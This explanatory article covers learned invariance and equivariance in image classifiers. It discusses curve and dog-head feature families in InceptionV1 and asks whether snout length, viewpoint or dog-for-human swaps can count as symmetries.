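# Learned invariance and equivariance in image networks beyond rotation

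## What do invariance and equivariance mean in an image network?

A system's response is invariant to a transformation of its input if the response stays the same. It is equivariant if the response changes by a fixed rule that depends on the transformation but not on the particular input. For example, if a program counts the coins in a photograph, the count is invariant to rotation because turning the photograph upside down does not change it. If the program lists the coins' positions, the list is equivariant because the positions rotate with the photograph.

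Engineers use invariance and equivariance to design neural networks that recognise images. The terms also describe what happens when a network learns, without being designed to, several copies of one feature that differ by a transformation, such as curve detectors in ten orientations. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) catalogues such copies, including some that differ in stranger ways than rotation, such as dog-head detectors for short and long snouts. Whether these also count as equivariance depends on how the term is defined.

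### Neurons, convolutions and features

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each category on a list, such as "beagle" or "teapot". It computes these scores through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies values from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results and, in the networks that matter most here, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and a neuron fires when its activation is high. During training, an algorithm runs labelled photographs through the network and adjusts the weights to bring the scores closer to the labels, without anyone specifying what the neurons in the middle layers should respond to.

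Most of the networks discussed here are convolutional. A convolution applies one small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image or of the previous layer. Its output is a map with one value per position, high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The 5-by-5 filters that link curve detectors in InceptionV1, a much-studied classifier, work this way. Researchers usually call the whole map one neuron because the same weights produce every value in it.

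A feature is a property of the input that a neuron responds to. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe edges and curves as typical features of early layers, and floppy ears and wheels as typical of later ones. Sometimes a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of several neurons, and sometimes a single neuron responds to several unrelated features. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about how far networks consist of meaningful features, and they present their own view as a deliberately speculative claim.

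Researchers commonly use two methods to find out what a neuron responds to. The first is feature visualisation, which *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes in detail. It starts from an image of random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats. Without constraints, this tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the neuron but resembles nothing in a photograph. Practitioners therefore add constraints, such as shifting, rotating or scaling the image slightly at each step, to favour patterns that activate the neuron despite these changes. The second method is simpler and involves running a large set of photographs through the network and looking at the ones that activate the neuron most.

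Visualisations and the photographs that most excite a neuron can both mislead. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) points out that many of the top photographs for one curve neuron in InceptionV1 show clocks, so someone who saw only those photographs might take it for a clock detector. Visualisation often shows just one of the things a neuron responds to. In *Feature Visualization*, the optimised image for one neuron suggested that it detected the top of a dog's head. More varied visualisations, checked against photographs, pointed to fur texture instead, and one of the photographs showed a spoon of about the right colour and texture. Inspection is good at suggesting what a neuron does, but finding out how its response changes when only one thing in the image changes requires making that change and measuring the response.

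### Groups, actions and the definition

The simplest changes to start with are turns of a square picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Any two of them combine into one of the four (270 degrees followed by 180 is the same as 90), the turn by 0 degrees does nothing, and each turn can be undone by one in the set. These properties make the set a group. *Learning Equivariant Representations* (Esteves, 2020) defines a group as a set with an associative way of combining any two members into a member, an identity that changes nothing, and an inverse for every member. The turns by 0 and 90 degrees alone do not form a group, because two turns of 90 make 180, which isn't in the set.

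A group action specifies what each member of a group does to objects of some kind. A quarter turn can act on an image by moving its pixels, and on a list of four numbers by shifting each number one place along. The identity must leave every object unchanged, and acting with one member and then another must give the same result as acting once with their combination. Translation, rotation and reflection are the classical symmetries, and they all act on images by rules about pixels that work for any picture.

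Write *x* for an image, *f* for the part of the network under study and *g* for a member of the group. Then *f* is equivariant if

*f*(*g*·*x*) = *g*·*f*(*x*)

for every *g* and every *x*. On the left, someone transforms the image and then runs the network. On the right, someone runs the network on the original image and then applies *g* to the response. The two routes must end in the same place.

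The symbol *g* stands for two actions here, one on images and one on responses, and the two need not be alike. Esteves therefore writes them with separate symbols. Invariance is the special case in which the action on the response does nothing, so that *f*(*g*·*x*) = *f*(*x*). Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, give an example in which the two actions differ. A standard filter called Sobel-X measures how brightness changes from left to right. Rotating the image by 180 degrees rotates the filter's output too, but also changes the sign of every value. The filter is equivariant to this rotation, but a test that accounted only for the rotation of the output, and not the sign change, would report a large error.

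The standard example is translation in a convolutional network. If a picture of a dog is shifted eight pixels to the right, the map that a convolution produces shifts by the same amount, because the same filter operates at every position. If a later step takes the largest value in the map, that value stays the same wherever the dog is, at least until part of it leaves the frame. Real networks approximate this behaviour because many layers keep only every second position or pool neighbouring values, and a one-pixel shift then has no exact counterpart in the coarser map.

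### Four detectors and a curve

Suppose a network has four curve detectors that are identical except that they prefer curves at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A curve at 0 degrees produces the activations (0.9, 0.2, 0.0, 0.2). The matching detector responds strongly, its two neighbours respond weakly, and the opposite one does not respond.

| Turn of the image | Detectors at 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | Maximum |
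|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.9, 0.2, 0.0, 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 90° | 0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.9 |
| 180° | 0.0, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 270° | 0.2, 0.0, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each quarter turn shifts the list by one place, with the last number moving round to the front, so the list is equivariant. The maximum stays at 0.9 and the sum at 1.3, so both are invariant.

The detector at 90 degrees is not equivariant by itself, because its activation before a quarter turn does not determine its activation afterward. The turn raises the activation from 0.2 to 0.9 if the curve starts at 0 degrees, but lowers it from 0.2 to 0.0 if the curve starts at 180 degrees. In this example, the four detectors are equivariant only when taken together. A set of features that are transformed versions of one another is called a feature family.

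The maximum also discards which way the curve was facing, since nobody can recover that from 0.9 alone. A classifier can use orientation even when the correct label doesn't depend on it, as with a teapot, which is still a teapot on its side. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, found this in a trained network whose final features come in four orientation slots that shift under quarter turns as the list above does. They averaged the weights that the network's last step gave to the four slots, so that only the sum over orientations could affect the answer. Accuracy fell by 9.19 percentage points on average over nine image collections, or by 4.90 points when the network had first trained on the large ImageNet collection.

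InceptionV1 has a family much like the imaginary one, but with ten curve detectors in one layer instead of four. When Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that activated one detector, its activation fell and the next detector's rose. The family fits the definition only approximately because the ten orientations leave some gaps.

### Built in or learned

A network can become equivariant in two ways. The first is by design, as when convolution makes a layer equivariant to translation. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) extended this construction to small groups of rotations and reflections. Both methods force certain weights to be equal. For instance, the example network could have a second layer of four curve detectors, each receiving the first-layer detector of its own orientation with weight 1 and the opposite detector with weight −0.5. For the curve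 at 0 degrees, the second layer then gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.0, 0.1), after the one negative total is set to zero. After a quarter turn of the image, it gives (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.0), the same list shifted by one place.

This works because the weight between two detectors depends only on the angle between them. If a single weight changes, for example so that the second-layer detector at 90 degrees receives its own orientation with weight 0.5, the turned image gives (0.1, 0.45, 0.1, 0.0), which is no longer a shifted copy. The general condition, which can be called weight symmetry, is that the weight between two features equals the weight between their transformed versions. In a full convolutional network, the filters have to turn as well. Hölzl and colleagues use a single 7-by-7 filter in four orientations. They chose quarter turns because these move each pixel of a square grid exactly onto another,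 whereas a 30-degree turn would require blending neighbouring pixels.

A network can instead learn equivariance from its training images, with no constraint on the weights. InceptionV1's curve detectors arose this way. Schlesinger and colleagues note that learned equivariance is not guaranteed, and they find that data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the images to the training set, usually strengthens it. Learned equivariance also varies with the transformation. In experiments on small networks, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) reports closer equivariance to left-right mirroring, which the training encouraged, than to up-down mirroring, which it did not. Even so, the networks trained to reproduce their input became partly equivariant to up-down mirroring. Depth also matters. In *SEIS*, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied small rotations, shifts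 and changes of scale to images and found that early layers preserve spatial structure, while deeper layers become more tolerant of these changes.

Whether built-in equivariance improves accuracy seems to depend on the amount of data. Hölzl and colleagues compared a standard convolutional network with a version that had quarter-turn equivariance built in. When both were trained from scratch, the built-in version was 10.26 points more accurate on average over the nine collections. When both had first trained on ImageNet, it was 2.84 points less accurate. From the trend across the collections, they estimate that the built-in version's advantage disappears at roughly 267,000 training images. This fits the idea that enough images can substitute for built-in structure, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the standard network had become equivariant or had found another way to the right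 labels.

A designer can choose whether to build rotation symmetry into a network. Many other changes can't be built in, because that requires an exact description of the transformation, and nobody has a pixel formula for lengthening the snout of any dog in a photograph. If a network handles such a change by a regular rule, it must have learned to. Three kinds of change can test whether networks do this. The first is snout length, where the dog stays the same apart from the shape of its face. The second is viewpoint, where the camera moves around an object or the object turns in depth, so that some surfaces disappear and others come into view. The third is a category swap, which replaces a dog with a human and keeps the pose and setting.

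Olah and colleagues reported features that come in versions for each of these, and judged that they "do seem to essentially be the same thing" as the classical kind. For the curve detectors, that would mean a list of activations that changes by one rule whatever the curve. For snouts, it would mean that the response to a short-snouted dog determines the response to a long-snouted one, by a rule that also holds for other dogs, including breeds not used to find it. Trained networks might instead just contain some detectors for short snouts and some for long ones.

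## Which transformations beyond rotation were reported in InceptionV1?

Olah and colleagues published their catalogue of feature families in *Distill* in December 2020. Nearly all of its examples come from InceptionV1, trained on ImageNet photographs, although they saw at least some equivariance in every network they had studied that was trained on natural images. They named five kinds of family: rotation, scale, hue, hue combined with rotation, and reflection. A final "miscellaneous" group contains the snouts, the humans and dogs, and the camera perspectives.

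These kinds are common at different depths. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues (2020) sorted the 1,056 neurons of the network's first five layers (conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b) into families. They call these layers early vision. Across them, the features progress from edges to simple shapes, object boundaries and crude detectors for very small heads. The ten curve detectors are in mixed3b.

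### From rotated copies to mirrored pairs

Rotated copies are most common in early vision. They include curve detectors, line detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or smooth texture on the other, such as where a sharply focused bird meets a blurred background. The number of copies needed depends partly on the feature's symmetry. A curve looks the same only after turning 360 degrees, but a line looks the same after 180, so line detectors only have to cover half a circle. Hatched textures repeat after 90 degrees.

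Copies of a feature at different scales are also common, but they are usually in different layers. InceptionV1 detects small circles in early layers and large circles in later ones. Enlarging a circle therefore moves the response from one layer to another, whereas rotating a curve moves it between detectors in the same layer. The definition of equivariance can still apply, but only to several layers taken together.

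Hue families contain detectors for the same pattern in different colours. The main example is the colour centre-surround unit, which responds to one hue in the middle and the opposite hue around it. The matching transformation shifts every hue in the image by the same angle around the colour wheel. Such units occur as late as the seventh or even eighth layer.

Colour contrast units, which are very common in early vision, vary in both hue and orientation. Each responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, such as green on the left and purple on the right. Moving both hues halfway around the colour wheel swaps the two colours, and so does turning the pattern by 180 degrees. Olah and colleagues write this as (hue + 180°, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180°). A chart with every hue along one side and every orientation along the other would therefore show each unit twice.

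In the middle layers, rotated copies of the same detector become less prominent and left-right mirrored pairs become common. The examples are detectors for dog snouts, S-shaped curves, and a human beside an animal. In the last case, swapping the human and the animal has the same effect as mirroring the picture. A likely reason for the mirrored pairs is that photographs show dogs facing left about as often as right, but seldom upside down.

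A miscellaneous group, described only briefly, includes short-snouted and long-snouted versions of the same dog-head feature, and human and dog versions of a single feature. It also includes units that are equivariant to camera perspective, but these come from a network trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, so only the snout examples and the human and dog versions belong to the ImageNet network. Olah and colleagues concede that people would not classically think of these as forms of equivariance, but judge them to be essentially the same thing.

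### Weights that turn with the feature

Features that look like rotated copies could have little in common inside the network. Olah and colleagues argue that they do have something in common, because the weights that connect them are symmetric too. They state the rule for an equivariant network as

*W*(*a* → *b*) = *W*(*T*(*a*) → *T*(*b*))

where *a* is a feature in one layer, *b* is a feature in a later layer, *W* is the weight between them and *T* is the transformation. This is the weight symmetry of the four-detector example. Convolution guarantees it when *T* is a translation. For the other transformations, the researchers found that InceptionV1 had learned to obey it approximately.

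The rule is simplest when the transformation leaves the earlier feature unchanged. Then *T*(*a*) = *a*, so *a* must connect in the same way to every copy of *b*, apart from the rotation of the filter. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes such a case. It reports fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a and traces their strongest weights to two clusters of neurons in the previous layer. One cluster responds to fine texture and the other to coarse texture, and both mostly ignore orientation. A detector has positive weights from the fine-texture cluster on one side and negative weights on the other, with the signs reversed for the coarse-texture cluster. Rotating this arrangement gives the next detector in the family. The fit isn't perfect, because at least one contributing neuron has spatial structure of its own, which the two-cluster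 description leaves out.

The same arrangement can also work in reverse, turning equivariant features into invariant ones. If several green-purple contrast units at different orientations sit around a circle with their green sides facing inward, a later neuron with positive weights from all of them responds to a green centre surrounded by purple. Rotating the picture doesn't change this neuron's response. Olah and colleagues point out that the weights in this circuit have the same pattern as those of the high-low frequency detectors, with inputs and outputs exchanged.

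Circles form from curves in a similar way, and this circuit is also the evidence for scale equivariance. The pattern of weights that combines small curves into a small circle in mixed3a also combines large curves into a large circle in mixed4a.

When two features both change under a transformation, the weight between them should depend only on how they are related. A hue detector has a positive weight from the earlier unit for the same hue, negative weights from units for slightly different hues, and weights near zero from units for very different hues. In another circuit, line detectors receive positive weights from colour contrasts across the line and negative weights from contrasts perpendicular to those, whatever the colours. This circuit is equivariant to rotation and turns hue-equivariant inputs into a hue-invariant output.

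These examples are clearer than the typical case. Olah and colleagues say they chose the hue and curve units because their weights are simple, and that other units have more complicated weights. The circuits therefore show that weight symmetry occurs in InceptionV1, but not how much of the network follows it or how closely.

*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) compares all 128 filters in the second convolutional layer of a VGG11 network with their left-right mirrored versions. After reordering, the mirrored filters closely match the originals. But the training penalised the network for giving different outputs to an image and its mirror image. The result therefore supports the idea that networks can store reflection symmetry in their weights, but is weaker evidence about whether ordinary training produces it.

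### Dog heads facing left and right

The most elaborate circuit detects dog heads. *Zoom In* describes two mirrored pathways in InceptionV1 that span three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, negative weights between the pathways allow evidence for one direction to reduce the response to the other. At the end, neurons with positive weights from both pathways respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases".

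The spatial weights suggest that the network's tolerance depends on how the parts of the animal are arranged, and does not come from the cruder method of responding to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. For example, units for a head with a neck receive positive weights from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. In the last step, the regions of positive weight extend from the centre in different directions for the two kinds of head, so the snouts can meet at the same point. The researchers were somewhat surprised that training had produced this separation. They also note that more direct connections run from parts of heads to the later detectors, so the two pathways are only part of the explanation.

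The December article uses the final step as an example of equivariant features becoming invariant, with weights that flip when the head flips. It also shows invariant features becoming equivariant in the human-beside-animal units. Human detectors have positive weights to the human side of each unit and negative weights to the animal side, while other units, mainly dog detectors, have the reverse. The two units in each pair have mirrored weights.

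The December article shows no comparable circuit for changing snout length, swapping human and dog versions of a feature, or changing the camera perspective. In a snout-length circuit, features for ears and fur should connect with nearly equal weights to the short-snouted and long-snouted head detectors, while snout features should swap roles. A later general dog detector should then receive similar weights from both head detectors.

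### Rotating the curves

The evidence for the curve family comes from measured responses as well as weights. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs and measured how the neurons responded. Each neuron's activation, plotted against orientation, forms a bell-shaped bump around the orientation it responds to most.

Photographs allow only some controlled changes, so the researchers also drew artificial curves and varied their orientation and radius. These drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness had little effect. The neurons also responded to angles when one arm lined up with the curve they detect, but rounding the angle into an arc raised the activation.

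These experiments also exposed flaws that feature visualisations could easily hide. Barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes shifted an activation by several standard deviations. The curve detector family had two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations it covered. The earlier curve detectors in mixed3a also responded weakly to curves facing the opposite way, while those in mixed3b did not. The evidence for the curve family is strong partly because these tests could have produced evidence against it.

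Schubert and colleagues ran a similar test on the high-low frequency detectors. They drew patterns with a fine texture on one side and a coarse one on the other, then varied the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each detector responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the detectors covered the full circle. The researchers found similar families in three other networks, between 29% and 33% of the way through each.

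Setting the weights by hand is a more demanding test of whether anyone understands them. Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*, building curve detectors by the method they had identified in InceptionV1. The hand-built neurons responded approximately like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

The evidence in the December 2020 article for the other kinds of family is thinner:

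| Transformation | Test with transformed images | Circuit with matching weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Yes, for curve detectors | Yes |
| Scale | No | Yes, from curves to circles |
| Hue | No | Yes, between centre-surround units |
| Hue with rotation | No | Yes, from colour contrasts to lines |
| Reflection | No | Yes, for dog heads and humans beside animals |
| Snout length | No | No |
| Human or dog | No | No |
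| Camera perspective | No | No |

For everything in the miscellaneous group, the article relies on the resemblance between pictures of features. That resemblance is a good reason to investigate, but it has several possible explanations. Two detectors whose pictures differ mainly in snout length may also respond to different fur, ears or head shapes. A network trained on ImageNet has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog, so a "short-snouted" detector could simply help recognise pugs and a few similar breeds. Lengthening the snout of some other dog might then reduce that detector's activation without raising that of its supposed partner.

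*An Overview of Early Vision* describes its neuron families as ad hoc, human-defined collections. The researchers suspected that some families were real, but they regarded many others as categories of convenience or had low confidence in them. They had studied some neurons for months and others for only a few minutes. They also left open how far later features could be classified in a similar way, and this uncertainty applies to features as complex as heads, humans and dogs.

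### Holes and sets weaker than a group

Olah and colleagues give three ways a family can depart from the mathematical definition. A transformed neuron can be missing, the transformations can have a weaker structure than a group, or they may not correspond to a simple action on the image.

InceptionV1's curve detectors leave gaps at some orientations, partly because the network also contains double curve detectors, each of which responds to curves in two orientations and helps cover the missing ones. The network may also represent curves at orientations that have no dedicated neuron, since Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to find further curve features spread over several neurons.

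Scale is a plausible example of a structure weaker than a group. Rotation eventually returns to its starting point, so the detector after the last orientation is the first one again. Scale has no such cycle, so a network has a largest circle detector, and no detector in the family is tuned to a larger circle. The larger the change in scale, the fewer detectors have a counterpart at the new size.

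The third departure applies most directly to the miscellaneous group, because there is no general rule for changing pixels to lengthen a snout. Olah and colleagues think the general structure remains despite such departures. This is easier to judge for a missing curve detector than for a transformation nobody has specified, because an experimenter can still rotate the image and see which neurons respond.

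A search for copied neurons can also miss equivariance. The researchers call transformed copies a special case and note that a network could be equivariant in many other ways. The response to a longer snout might follow a fixed rule involving many neurons, none of which looks like a short- or long-snouted version of another. Using pictures of individual neurons to look for a common rule can therefore produce both false positives and false negatives.

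### One template for many neurons

These families matter to interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, because they reduce the number of things to understand. Olah and colleagues compare a family to a computer program that repeats the same function many times. A reader who recognises the copies only has to understand the function once. Convolution already greatly reduces the work in this way, because researchers can study one neuron map instead of the tens of thousands of translated copies they would face in a biological visual system. Olah and colleagues hoped that the right equivariant design could make early vision simpler by another factor of ten.

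Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons came in 16 rotated copies and the other half were rotationally invariant. They made no effort to tune it, and its accuracy was abysmal, but its mixed3b layer contained counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for curves, object boundaries, sharp protruding curves and parted fur. They had already identified these families in InceptionV1 by inspection, so they regard the appearance of similar features under an imposed symmetry as a successful prediction, though it covers only rotation.

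A template is also risky when the copies are inexact. The researchers warn that one unit may have slightly different connections or a small exception, which someone who treats the family as equivariant would miss. For curves, rotating the images can reveal the exception. Someone who studies a dog detector and assumes that its human version works the same way is making a claim about a neuron that nobody has examined.

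Problem 7.7 in *Image Model Interpretability*, a table of open problems posed by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, is to look for equivariance in the late layers of vision models. The suggested starting point is OpenAI Microscope, a website with visualisations of individual neurons and the photographs that activate them. Looking through it could turn up more candidates like the snout detectors, but measuring their equivariance would take a further experiment.

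Later work has mostly studied transformations that have an exact rule. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, automated the search for families in mixed3b, using rotations and reflections. *Rotation Equivariance in Primate IT Cortex* (2024) reports a test closer to the perspective units, using three-dimensional objects seen from many directions. The experiment measured responses in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects, and in networks trained on ImageNet. Even the most equivariant part of the cortical response was no more equivariant than a network's features or the pixels of the images. This result is about whole populations of responses, so it doesn't show whether a few units are equivariant. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled test of the original snout, human-dog or perspective units.

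## Can snout length or a dog-for-human swap count as a symmetry?

Rotating an image by 90 degrees meets four conditions that make equivariance easy to define. It works on every image, whether the image shows a dog or random noise. The result can be computed from the pixels without knowing what the image shows. Rotations combine into other rotations, and each has an inverse. Finally, one rule gives the network's new response for every input. For example, the list of four curve detector responses shifts by one place, whatever the curve.

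Viewpoint, snout length and category swaps do worse:

| Condition | Quarter turn | Viewpoint change | Snout length | Category swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works on every image | Yes | Only on pictures of scenes | Only on animals with snouts | Only on dogs and humans |
| Pixels settle the result | Yes | No | No | No |
| Combines and has an inverse | Yes | For scenes, but not for images | Only between end points | Only with a one-to-one pairing |
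| One rule for the response | Roughly, for curve detectors | Untested for the original units | Untested for the original units | Untested for the original units |

Restricting the set of images easily repairs the condition in the top row. The other conditions are harder to repair.

### Turning an object in depth

Camera moves can be combined and undone, so they form a group that acts on scenes. For example, walking 30 degrees around a chair and then another 20 is the same as walking 50, and walking back undoes it. *Cross-Domain 3D Equivariant Image Embeddings* (2018) points out that rotating an object in three dimensions does not act directly on the pixels, because a photograph is a projection of the scene. *Equivariant Single View Pose Prediction Via Induced and Restricted Representations* (2023) explains that the only rotations that do are those within the picture plane, which are ordinary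 rotations of a flat picture.

Suppose two identical mugs stand with their handles hidden behind them, one handle slightly to the left and the other slightly to the right. Their photographs are the same. If someone turns both mugs by the same small angle, one handle may come into view while the other stays hidden. "Turn the mug by 20 degrees" therefore has two possible results for the same photograph. *Defining an action of SO(d)-rotations on images generated by projections* (2022) formalizes this problem for the projected images of molecules that electron microscopes make. If two orientations of an object give the same image, a further rotation can have several results for that image, but a group action allows only one.

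*Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations* (2014) argues that it is unsatisfactory to treat a change of viewpoint as a smooth, reversible warping of the picture, because a movement in three dimensions can bring new structures into the image. Even a tiny step to the side can reveal a lamp behind a door. If a network responds to viewpoint by a regular rule, it must have learned what the hidden sides of objects usually look like. A rule that holds for mugs might then fail for an object unlike any in the training photographs.

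### Snouts at the end of the scale

Suppose dogs' snouts come in five lengths, from 1 for a pug to 5 for a borzoi, and "longer" adds one step. If "longer" leaves a borzoi unchanged, following it with "shorter" turns a 5 into a 4, although the same two steps return a 3 to 3. "Shorter" is then not the inverse of "longer". If "longer" is undefined for borzois, it doesn't work on every dog.

Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, analyse the same problem for an agent that moves around a grid. They prove that its actions form a group action exactly when every action is possible in every state and each action has an inverse that works from every state. On a two-by-two grid whose opposite edges join up, all sequences of moves reduce to four distinct actions, which form a group. Adding one wall raises the number to 26 if blocked moves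 do nothing, and to 59 if the agent cannot attempt them, and neither set is a group. With the 26 actions, the agent can always get back to where it started, but the way back depends on the starting position. A snout at its maximum length cannot be lengthened, just as an agent facing a wall cannot move forward.

Mathematicians call the version with undefined moves a partial action, in which each member of the group applies to only some of the objects. For snouts, the group would consist of adding or subtracting any number of steps, and a result would exist only between 1 and 5. *Partial actions* (2016) gives a theorem that every partial action on a set extends to a full action on some larger set. For snouts, the larger set would include dogs with snouts of length −2 and 40. Such an extension always exists, so it is no evidence that snout length has any special structure, and a network can't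 be tested on photographs of dogs that can't exist.

In practice, defining the change in pixels is a bigger obstacle than the end points. Shortening a snout seen from the side uncovers background that the photograph doesn't show. "Longer" is also ambiguous, because adding two centimetres to a pug's snout changes its face far more than adding 10% does. Someone with a three-dimensional model of a dog can settle these questions, but the transformation then acts on the model, and applying it to an ordinary photograph requires guessing what the photograph leaves out.

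### A human counterpart for every dog

Swapping a dog for a human and back again should return the same dog. This requires pairing each dog with exactly one human, and vice versa. If a beagle and a pug in the same pose become the same man, swapping back can recover at most one of them. With a one-to-one pairing, swapping and doing nothing form a two-member group, as mirroring and doing nothing do.

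Any one-to-one pairing of dogs with humans gives a valid group. Three dogs and three humans, for example, can be paired in six ways, and the mathematics doesn't determine which human corresponds to the pug. Keeping the pose and setting fixed narrows the choice but leaves the human's age, build and clothes open, and it is unclear what human action should correspond to wagging a tail.

Software that translates between two collections of pictures has the same ambiguity. CycleGAN, the system in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017), learns to translate without matched examples, partly by requiring that translating a picture and then translating it back returns the original. *Translating and Segmenting Multimodal Medical Volumes* (2018) shows that this requirement does not determine the translation. Someone could add any reversible distortion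 to the first translation and its inverse to the second, and the original would still come back. When CycleGAN's developers tried turning dogs into cats, the system made only minimal changes. They suspected that its design suited changes of colour and texture better than changes of shape. Newer image generators may well draw a more convincing cat, but they would not remove the ambiguity.

It is also debatable whether a change of category counts as a symmetry. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos et al., 2018) describes symmetry transformations as changes to some properties of the world that leave others unchanged. A swap fits this description, since the category changes while the pose and setting stay the same. Yet in the paper's examples the object keeps its identity, as an apple does whether it lies on a table or in a bag, while swapping a dog for a human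 changes what the object is.

### When the active neuron changes, and when its value does

Suppose an experimenter has settled these questions and has a set of paired images. The network's response must still change by one rule. This condition is weaker than it sounds, because Higgins and colleagues' mathematics implies that a rule always exists for a network that never gives two inputs the same response. One can work back from the response to the input, transform the input and run the network again. In symbols, with *z* for the response,

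*g*·*z* = *f*(*g*·*f*⁻¹(*z*))

Even a network that just copied its pixels would meet the condition for any transformation with a definite result on each image, so the condition must restrict the kind of rule allowed. One option is to allow only linear rules, which multiply the activations by a fixed table of numbers. Another is to allow only rules that swap activations between neurons. Testing the rule on held-out objects guards against one that only lists a separate answer for each dog.

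The literature on capsule networks describes two forms such a rule can take. A capsule is a small group of neurons that describes one thing, such as a nose, with several numbers. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) calls equivariance place-coded if a discrete change in a property changes which neurons represent the object, and rate-coded if a continuous change in the property changes the values of the same neurons. *Learning with Capsules* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) explains that convolution is place-coded for translation because shifting the image moves the activity to other positions in the map. The curve detectors are also mainly place-coded, although their overlapping responses change gradually as the curve turns.

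Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang (2011), in *Transforming Auto-encoders*, built a network with rate-coded position, in which each capsule produced horizontal and vertical coordinates and a probability that its part of the digit was present. When an image was shifted sideways by three pixels, the horizontal coordinate changed by a corresponding amount. A capsule gave wrong coordinates near the edge of the range it could represent. Hinton and colleagues considered this harmless as long as the probability fell to zero there, so that the capsule had no effect. A code for snout length could have similar limits at the ends of its range.

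*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) examined properties closer to snout length. Its network was trained on handwritten digits and had a final capsule of 16 numbers for each digit. A second network redrew the digit from these numbers, so the researchers could change one number at a time and see what it represented. One number almost always controlled the digit's width. Others controlled features that only some digits have, such as the length of the tail of a 2 or the size of the loop of a 6. Nobody had specified these properties in advance. But each number belonged to one digit's capsule, so the results provide no evidence of a rule that holds across digits. The experiment also changed the numbers to see how the picture changed, whereas equivariance concerns how the numbers change when the picture does.

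*Attention routing between capsules* (2019) reports an experiment that rotated or shifted each of 10,000 test digits and recorded how the output capsules changed. The changes that a transformation caused lined up strongly in one direction, with average alignment scores between 0.83 and 0.88 for the six transformations, compared with 0.31 for random vectors. This suggests a rate-coded response, but the scores do not compare the directions for different digits, and the experiment tested only classical transformations. Capsules in general may not behave this way, since *Building Deep Equivariant Capsule Networks* (Venkatraman, Balasubramanian and Sarma, 2019) notes that they usually come with no provable guarantee of equivariance.

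In a place code for snout length, activity would move from a short-snout detector to a long-snout detector as the snout grew. In a rate code, one neuron might instead become steadily more active. Place codes are easier to find by inspection, because they produce the rows of similar pictures in the InceptionV1 catalogue. A feature visualisation of a rate-coded neuron would show only the picture that activates it most, perhaps a dog with a very long snout, so the neuron would seem to have no partner.

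Rate codes are also harder to read from a single neuron, because its activation could fall if the snout is shorter or if the dog is blurred. Capsules avoid this problem by representing an object's presence separately from its properties. InceptionV1's neurons don't separate the two, although a direction across many neurons could represent snout length separately.

### Ways to keep the word "symmetry"

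If the strict definition excludes snouts and swaps, a looser one might include them. The most ambitious option moves the group from the image to the scene. Higgins and colleagues write *w* for the state of the world, which a camera turns into an image and a network turns into a response. With *f* now standing for both steps together, their condition is

*g*·*f*(*w*) = *f*(*g*·*w*)

This definition has the same form as the usual one, but *g* now acts on hidden factors such as the position, colour or orientation of an object. Higgins and colleagues tested the idea on a simple world in which one object moved around a grid and changed colour. An object that moved off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge, and the colours also formed a cycle, so each kind of change was a group. They trained a network to compress pictures of this world, and it learned roughly separate coordinates for horizontal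 position, vertical position and colour. These coordinates did not wrap around as the real factors did.

They also require that, in a disentangled representation, each part of the response changes with only one of the separate groups. This rules out splitting three-dimensional rotation into three independent parts, one per axis, because the order of the rotations matters. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then another leaves it facing differently than the same turns in reverse order. Orientation as a whole can still be separate from colour.

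If the group acts on the scene rather than the image, viewpoint becomes a genuine symmetry and snout length becomes at least a well-defined quantity. But the hidden factors of an ordinary photograph aren't observed, so *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) evaluates the map from data to responses instead of the map from world to responses. Hidden surfaces are also a problem, because two scenes that look alike get the same response even if their transformed versions would get different ones. Higgins and colleagues suggest that a viewer could resolve this by moving around, but a classifier with one photograph can't.

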